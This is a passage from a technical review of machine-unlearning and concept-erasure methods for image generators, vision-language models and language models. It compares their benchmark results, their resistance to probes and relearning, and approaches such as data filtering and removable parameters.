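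ESD, AdvUnlearn and STEREO all appear to remove the style when tested with ordinary prompts, but the text-free probe still brought it back in roughly half to two thirds of cases.

Their training explains part of this. ESD sets a target only for prompts that contain the concept, so it places no direct constraint on what the generator does with an empty prompt. VisualErase has the same weakness when it trains only with captions, and the probe recovers the style in 66% of cases. Training only with an empty prompt lowers that to 2%, and training with both lowers it to zero. But without the third term, FID rises to 22.0.

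It is less clear how much of the recovered style had remained in the other models. The probe starts from a picture, and Stable Diffusion's starting noise contains 16,384 numbers at this image size, enough to encode much of that picture. A generator that had never seen a Van Gogh might therefore reproduce some of the style from the noise. Running the probe on such a generator would test this, and soft-token tests of language models needed the same control. Xiang and colleagues report no such test.

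VisualErase's result of zero doesn't rule out that the probe itself supplies the Van Gogh style. VisualErase trained the generator to turn noisy Van Gogh pictures into realistic ones with an empty prompt, so the generator might resist the probe even if the probe were supplying the style.

Largely the same researchers designed the probe and used it to test their own method. In one test, each rate came from 50 cases. If the other tests were the same size, a result of zero would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%.

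The nudity results depend on which detector does the counting.

| Method | Ordinary prompts, own check | Ordinary prompts, NudeNet | Text-free probe, own check | Text-free probe, NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 94.1% | 42.4% | 100.0% |
| ESD | 2.5% | 21.2% | 39.0% | 86.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0% | 8.5% | 44.9% | 92.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 47.5% | 97.5% |
| VisualErase | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 19.5% |

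VisualErase has the lowest rate in the text-free probe under both detectors, but the rate is zero under only one of them. Some of its pictures add clothing, and others contain a blur that the generator has learned to draw, which Xiang and colleagues count as a success in their check. They also chose the settings for this task from results that included the same probe, which probably inflates the final score.

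The celebrity erasure tests used Taylor Swift. The probe recovered her likeness in 100% of cases from the original model, 96% after ESD, 94% after STEREO and 6% after VisualErase. VisualErase's highest rate across the seven tests was 8%. Xiang and colleagues looked at the eight pictures that the face detector had counted as Swift in three of the text-based tests and judged that none resembled her.

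All of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. It has separate cross-attention layers, which many current generators lack.

### Newer generators

Z-Image, a 2025 image generator, puts prompt tokens and pieces of the image into one sequence and processes both with the same parameters. In *Z-Erase*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that applying the older fine-tuning methods directly to Z-Image Turbo made it produce noise. Because the parameters are shared, an update that suppressed a word also changed how the model drew.

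Their remedy applies the update only to the text. If H_text and H_image are the activations for the two parts of the sequence, W a shared grid and ΔW the change that training makes, the layer computes

text: H_text × (W + ΔW)

image: H_image × W

Z-Erase then trains ΔW with an ESD-style target, a penalty on attention to the unwanted words, and a term that preserves other concepts. It raises the weight on the preservation term whenever a training step harms other concepts by more than a set tolerance.

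The table shows what detectors found in images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts. The two quality scores are for the models with nudity erased. Jiang and colleagues applied the same remedy to the older fine-tuning methods, which would have failed without it.

| Method | Nudity detections | Violence detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 649 | 1,086 | 26.33 | 31.47 |
| ESD (version for nudity) | 362 | 668 | 31.96 | 27.13 |
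| MACE | 199 | 382 | 28.75 | 30.48 |
| UCE | 157 | 561 | 38.38 | 21.66 |
| Z-Erase | 161 | 324 | 26.46 | 31.25 |

Z-Erase removed about three quarters of the nudity detections and 70% of the violence with almost no loss of general quality. UCE removed slightly more nudity but badly damaged the generator.

Z-Erase was less effective against hostile prompts. On a separate set of prompts for nudity, attacks on it succeeded 10.5% of the time without any special effort and 42.8% in the hardest test, compared with 83.2% and 96.8% for the original model. Erasing people also worked less well. When Jiang and colleagues erased 50 celebrities, a classifier's accuracy in recognising them fell from 33.9% to 23.5%, and its accuracy on 50 others that the model was supposed to keep fell from 32.2% to 28.3%.

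In *OPSD-Erase*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute incomplete erasure to a mismatch between training and use. Many methods train on noisy pictures from the original model or a fixed dataset. Once erasure begins to work, the edited model's half-finished pictures no longer look like those used in training, and small errors at each step can add up.

OPSD-Erase therefore has the edited model draw a picture from noise and corrects it at every step along the way. Let μ(x_t, c) be the next half-finished picture that a model produces from x_t under prompt c. The loss is

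L = average over the edited model's own steps of ½‖μ_θ(x_t, "cat") − μ₀(x_t, "dog")‖²

where μ₀ comes from the frozen original. When someone asks for a cat, the model learns to take the step that the original would have taken for a dog. For prompts that have nothing to do with cats, the same loss uses the same prompt on both sides, which preserves the original behaviour.

Sexual content in response to I2P prompts fell from 34.69% to 0.54% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with FID nearly unchanged, and from 10.63% to 1.07% on Z-Image. When Zheng and colleagues erased all seven I2P categories from Z-Image, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 12.2% to 4.1%.

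An ESD-style method scored lower on that last task, at 1.3%, but it damaged the generator so badly that its pictures contained little for the detector to flag. Its score on GenEval, which measures whether a picture matches its prompt, fell from 61.21 to 14.48, compared with 55.23 for OPSD-Erase.

OPSD-Erase also handled a series of removal requests better than many language-model methods do. Zheng and colleagues replaced ten everyday objects one after another, such as bananas with apples and umbrellas with swords. A model that reads images then detected none of the original objects in the test pictures, and the GenEval score was 61.58, about the same as before. Unrelated objects may be easier to separate than a thousand similar phone numbers.

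Zheng and colleagues considered only users who type prompts, not those who train the model further or start from an existing picture. Their results therefore do not show whether the erased concepts remain in the model's parameters. The method also needs a suitable replacement for everything it erases, and a poorly chosen one could be unnatural or biased.

BLOCK, a method from Kumar and colleagues, replaces a single layer, the one that carries the encoded prompt into the drawing part of the generator. The new layer imitates the old one but splits the prompt into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The developer can then redirect the features for one style or object. On Flux, a 12-billion-parameter generator, BLOCK improved style removal on UnlearnCanvas by up to 21 percentage points over earlier methods.

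They say that even users who have the parameters cannot detach this safeguard, because the generator needs the layer to work. That holds only if the developer never released the original layer. If the model is already public, anyone with an old copy could put the original layer back.

### Models that read images

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in text. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes along with the question's tokens. The model may have learned a single fact from captions, articles and photographs together, and it can recall that fact in response to either a picture or text.

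Suppose a company trains an image-reading model to stop answering "What is Nora Velden's phone number?" A user then uploads a photograph of her shop front and asks for the business's number. If the model recognises the shop, it may output the number even though the user never typed her name.

Unlearning spreads most between inputs with similar activations. If a written question about a shop's number and a photograph of the shop produce very different activations, suppressing the answer to the question may hardly affect the answer to the photograph. If the number is painted on the shop window, the model can read it from the photograph, so a correct answer doesn't show that it remembers the number.

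Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, survey methods that try to limit the change to the relevant parameters. One common approach gives each parameter a mark in a mask S, 1 if it matters for the forget set and 0 if it doesn't. The update is then

Δθ = −η × S × gradient of (forget loss + λ × retain loss)

with S and the gradient multiplied entry by entry, so parameters marked 0 stay as they were. Other methods prune the parts of the network that carry the unwanted association, or subtract from the parameters the change that learning it would make.

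MLLMU-Bench tests such methods on private details. It has profiles of 500 fictional people and 153 celebrities, and its questions come both with and without a picture. The fictional profiles serve the same purpose as TOFU's invented authors, and the celebrity profiles test whether the model retains real knowledge that it should keep.

A 2025 benchmark by Patil and colleagues uses sensitive information that models learned in pretraining. It tests whether unlearned information can be recovered by rewording the question, altering the picture, or looking for the answer in the model's hidden states.

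Until recently, most methods for these models had results on only one or two benchmarks. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) combines five benchmarks and twelve methods in one software framework. It compares ten of the methods on the task of forgetting a tenth of the profiles in MLLMU-Bench. The next table gives some of the results. The resistance score combines tests that change the model, tests that change the input, and membership inference. The overall score is the average of the other three scores. Chen and colleagues treat higher scores as better throughout.

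| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Resistance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught all the profiles | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 |
| Never taught the profiles to forget | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 |
| Gradient difference | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 |
| UNDIAL | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 | 0.640 |
| NPO | 0.749 | 0.382 | 0.757 | 0.630 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 |

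MIP-Editor, which edits paths of influential neurons, tied for first place with gradient difference, one of the simplest methods for language models. On average, methods designed for vision-language models did slightly worse overall than general methods. Gradient ascent had the best resistance because it severely damaged the model.

The first two rows make the ranking hard to trust. A model trained on the private profiles scores 0.687 for forgetting, and one that was never trained on them scores 0.696. A measure that barely separates these two models is of very little use for comparing the ones in between. Gradient difference scores 0.781, far above the reference model, so by that standard it may have forgotten too much. The untouched model also scores 0.622 overall, higher than three of the ten unlearning methods.

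Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by its forgetting and utility scores on the same test questions used for their results, so those scores are probably better than they would be on new questions. Their measure of resistance to changed inputs also combines several unrelated tests with text questions about facts learned with pictures, so it doesn't show how often those facts came back when the model was asked about them in text.

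Their audit of the measures may explain the weak forgetting score. Like Dorna and colleagues, they tested how well each of 13 measures distinguished models trained on the facts from models trained without them. Multiple-choice accuracy scored 0.604 and fill-in-the-blank accuracy 0.626, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A comparison of truth ratios with those of a reference model scored 0.991, but it was less stable when they compressed or retrained the models. BLEU, which counts short runs of words that an answer shares with the correct one, scored 0.910 and was the most reliable overall. The combined forgetting score includes both weak accuracy measures, which could hide differences that the better measures detect.

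## What makes removal more complete?

Most unlearning methods adjust a finished model whose parameters already mix the unwanted content with everything else, and further training often restores that content. A developer who wants the removal to last can plan the training so that later deletions take little compute, train a new network to reproduce the model's behaviour, change the finished model more selectively, or keep the content out of the main parameters from the start.

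### Splitting the training data

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, without sharing information between them. The models then vote on each answer.

Suppose a developer splits a million records into 10 shards of 100,000 and trains a separate model on each, and Nora's record is in shard 7. The developer deletes her record and retrains the seventh model on the other 99,999 records in that shard. The other nine models were not trained on her record, so they stay as they are. This takes about a tenth as much computation as retraining all ten models, and the unlearning is exact.

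Dividing the data into slices can reduce retraining further. The developer trains each model on 10,000 records, then on 20,000, and so on up to 100,000, saving the parameters before each addition. With the same number of passes at each step, the ten steps process 550,000 records. If Nora's record arrived in the last slice, the developer repeats only the last step, processing 100,000 records instead of 550,000. If it was in the first slice, the developer must repeat all ten steps. Averaged over the ten slices, the developer repeats 70% of the work.

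The savings shrink as requests accumulate. If k requests fall on the 10 shards at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is

10 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ)

This is 1 for one request, about 6.5 for ten and 9.6 for thirty. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard.

Small shards can also make models less accurate. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, removing 8 records from a classifier of shopping data was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, removing 39 pictures was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained model cut that loss to about two points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the data used to train the starting model.

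SISA can't help with a finished language model, because one network has learned from every page and nobody can divide it into the ten that separate training would have produced. It is also unattractive for a new model, because each of the ten networks would learn from a tenth of the text and the company would have to run all ten for every answer. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) notes that adding shards raises the cost of training and use while weakening the combined model. A variant called APA splits only the data for small adapters, which keeps answers fast, but the same paper describes it as generalising poorly and using a lot of memory. APA would also leave anything the underlying model learned in pretraining. And if Nora's number appears on pages in four shards, the developer has to find all four.

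### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers often use it to make smaller models that are cheaper to run. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that knowledge hidden in the teacher can fail to pass to the student.

Their first experiment suggests that outputs alone are not enough to judge unlearning. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a reference model of the same size on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference model's probabilities in both languages, until those probabilities hardly differed. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started with random parameters and was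 trained to match the same reference model, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model did.

The student's loss explains the difference:

L = average over the training text of D(P_teacher ‖ P_student)

where D is the KL divergence. Only the teacher's output probabilities enter the formula. If the teacher holds a fact that never affects those probabilities, the loss is the same with or without the fact, so training can't write it into a fresh student. The bilingual model, by contrast, already had its knowledge of Korean, and the loss did nothing to remove whatever its outputs didn't show.

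In practice the developer has no reference model, so an unlearned model has to be the teacher. Lee and colleagues made teachers with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over the possible next tokens. The students relearned the unwanted material much more slowly than their teachers, and sometimes nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on how good the teacher was. In a test of forgetting multiplication and division, the RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of those problems and scored only 62% on addition and subtraction. The MaxEnt teacher scored 1.3% and 80%, and its student resisted relearning better than the RMU teacher's student did.

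Training a student from scratch is expensive. The researchers' cheaper method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. It replaces every parameter θ with

(1 − α) × θ + α × β × N

where N is random noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a parameter of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.212. A larger α erases more of the original and takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. If the same proportion held for Llama 3.1 70B, the repair would cost roughly $8 million to $11 million, compared with $14 million for retraining. The figure comes from much smaller models, though.

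On Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with 2 billion parameters, the gain was smaller. Lee and colleagues used milder damage and repaired the model with text amounting to 0.015% of its original training data. The model relearned WMDP's hazardous knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. The approach makes most sense for a company that already plans to distil its model, since unlearning first adds little to the cost.

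### Changing what relearning doesn't touch

RepSelect keeps the original network and takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) first investigated why relearning works so quickly. They took the activations that WMDP's biology texts produce in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and ranked directions by how much the activations vary along them. The top 50 also accounted for 36.4% of the variation on harmless text. These top directions corresponded to words such as "virus", "outbreaks" and "the", while lower-ranked ones corresponded to specialist details.

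Ordinary unlearning methods made 33% to 41% of their measured changes in the top 50 directions, and fine-tuning on similar texts made 34% of its changes there. The unlearning methods therefore damaged shared knowledge in the same directions where relearning would repair it. RepSelect made only about 6% of its changes in those directions.

To do this, it calculates the gradient on the forget set and finds up to 512 of its strongest directions. If λᵢ is the strength of a direction and λ_min the strength of the weakest one on the list, RepSelect rescales the update along each:

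new component = (λ_min / λᵢ) × old component

If an update has a component of 3 along a direction of strength 10 and a component of 1 along a direction of strength 1, dividing each component by its direction's strength gives 0.3 and 1. Most of the change then falls on the second, more specific direction.

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models and five kinds of content: hazardous biology, computer security, facts about famous people, encouragement of animal abuse, and flattery of the user. They stopped each method once it had disturbed the model's handling of ordinary text by the same small amount. They then trained the models for ten passes on related examples and measured how probable the answers to other examples became. In all 15 combinations of model and content, RepSelect's lasting reduction was 4 to 40 times that of the best of five older methods, with a median of 10.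 For biology on Llama, the probability per token was 0.017 after unlearning and at most 0.033 after relearning. It reached only 0.023 in a recovery test designed around RepSelect's mechanism. MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% to 2% of the original, and a run took 5 to 20 minutes.

Some of the large ratios reflect how little the older methods achieved. On the animal abuse data, for example, RepSelect's lasting reduction could be as small as 13% per token. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds: 0.87⁵⁰ is about 0.1%, so a particular 50-token answer becomes about a thousand times less likely. This argument is good for a passage from a novel, which has one correct wording, but weaker for harmful advice, which a model can word in many different ways. The biology relearning set had only 282 examples, including paraphrases, and a determined person could train for much longer on much more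 text.

### Keeping the content out of training

To keep text about biological threats out of their models, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data in up to two stages:

1. A program looks for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those it judges to be about the unwanted subject.

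The stricter version skips the classifier and drops everything the list catches, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $5,800 at $2 per GPU-hour. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the removed subject, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the removed knowledge, but it quickly undid a method that scrambles activations. The researchers also added false documents about the subject, expecting them to confuse the models further. The documents gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' test scores, perhaps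 because even false biology helped them guess.

Filtering whole documents wastes useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier was set to catch 98% of the unwanted documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. On Nora's page, such a filter could hide the seven digits and keep the sentence about Duluth.

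Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured success by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, that was less than 1/7,000 of the compute spent with token filtering, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

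Developers already filter training data for several purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal details, as well as removing duplicate text to reduce memorisation. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

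Training can make a subject harder for a model to learn than if the model had never seen it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary training on filtered data with gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained only on filtered data. The filtered model already had little medical knowledge to remove, so the difference reflects extra resistance to relearning rather than more complete removal. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes the related point that leaving data out does not determine how fast a model will later learn it, so slow relearning can't prove that information is missing.

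Filtering depends on recognising the content, and that may get harder. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) asks whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filters, and whether they could infer dangerous knowledge from harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering also can't stop a model from using what a user or a search tool puts in the prompt. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences, but for these reasons recommends combining it with others.

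### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

If a filter misses a document, what the model learns from it can end up anywhere in the network. Shilov and colleagues' method, SGTM, reserves a few parameters for the unwanted subject and treats training text in three ways:

- Text labelled as the unwanted subject changes only the reserved parameters.
- Text labelled as safe runs with the reserved parameters set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
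- Unlabelled text can change everything.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. Labelling mistakes do less harm with this method because, once the reserved parameters specialise in a subject, unlabelled text about it mostly changes them too. In one test, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a small bilingual model after leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The model then knew about as much Spanish as it would have learned from ordinary training on 965,000 tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled text. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

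Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Relearning the subject took 350 fine-tuning steps, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 50 after RMU. Their method needed 5% to 6% more compute for the same general performance. They expect that their models, like filtered ones, could still use knowledge supplied in the prompt.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects, each with its own removable module. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. The paper's method, GRAM, needs one training run to produce the five versions tested, while filtering would need five. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. However, the relearning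 test used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a model to partly recover the removed knowledge if it is trained on much more.

SGTM and GRAM have to be in place before pretraining, but REX starts from a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) introduced REX for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. REX adds eight experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that hazardous text uses most relative to general text. During further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts, and the model processes general text without them. The developer then removes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

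The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing scores 25%. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of general instructions that excluded the life sciences.

| Model | Original | REX | REX, after fine-tuning | RMU | RMU, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
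| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

REX withstood fine-tuning far better than RMU, but the comparison favours REX. Jin and colleagues put the extra experts back before fine-tuning to absorb anything hazardous the model relearned, then removed them again. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so we can infer little from the results about what would happen if that person trained the model further.

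Cutting out the experts also accounted for only part of the removal. On Intern-S2, it lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step then lowered it to 29.6%. That may be why this model recovered the most. Other knowledge declined moderately. Qwen3.5's MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, and across the three models, more than half of the MMLU drop came from biology and health subjects.

### Which approach fits which request

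If Nora's request arrives after training, the company can no longer choose sharding, filtering or reserved parameters for the current model.

| Approach | When the developer must decide | Cost | Resistance to relearning | Content it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharding (SISA) | Before training | One model per shard, and lower accuracy on hard tasks | Same as a model that never saw the data | Individual records in simple classifiers |
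| Distillation (UNDO) | Any time after training | 60–80% of retraining at the strongest setting | Close to filtering in small models, weaker in the one larger test | Whole subjects or abilities |
| RepSelect | After training, before release | Minutes of computing, and 1–2% on MMLU | Much better than older unlearning methods, in tests with little relearning data | Specific facts and fixed wording |
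| Filtering | Before pretraining | Under 1% of training compute, and some useful text | Survived 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | Subjects a classifier can recognise, and details such as phone numbers |
| Reserved parameters (SGTM, GRAM) | Before pretraining | 5–6% more compute for SGTM | Similar to filtering, in small models or short tests | Subjects that are hard to label fully, or that some users need |
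| Added experts (REX) | After pretraining, before release | Further training, and 4–6 points on MMLU for biology | Good when the developer fine-tunes before removing the experts | Hazardous subjects in mixture-of-experts models |
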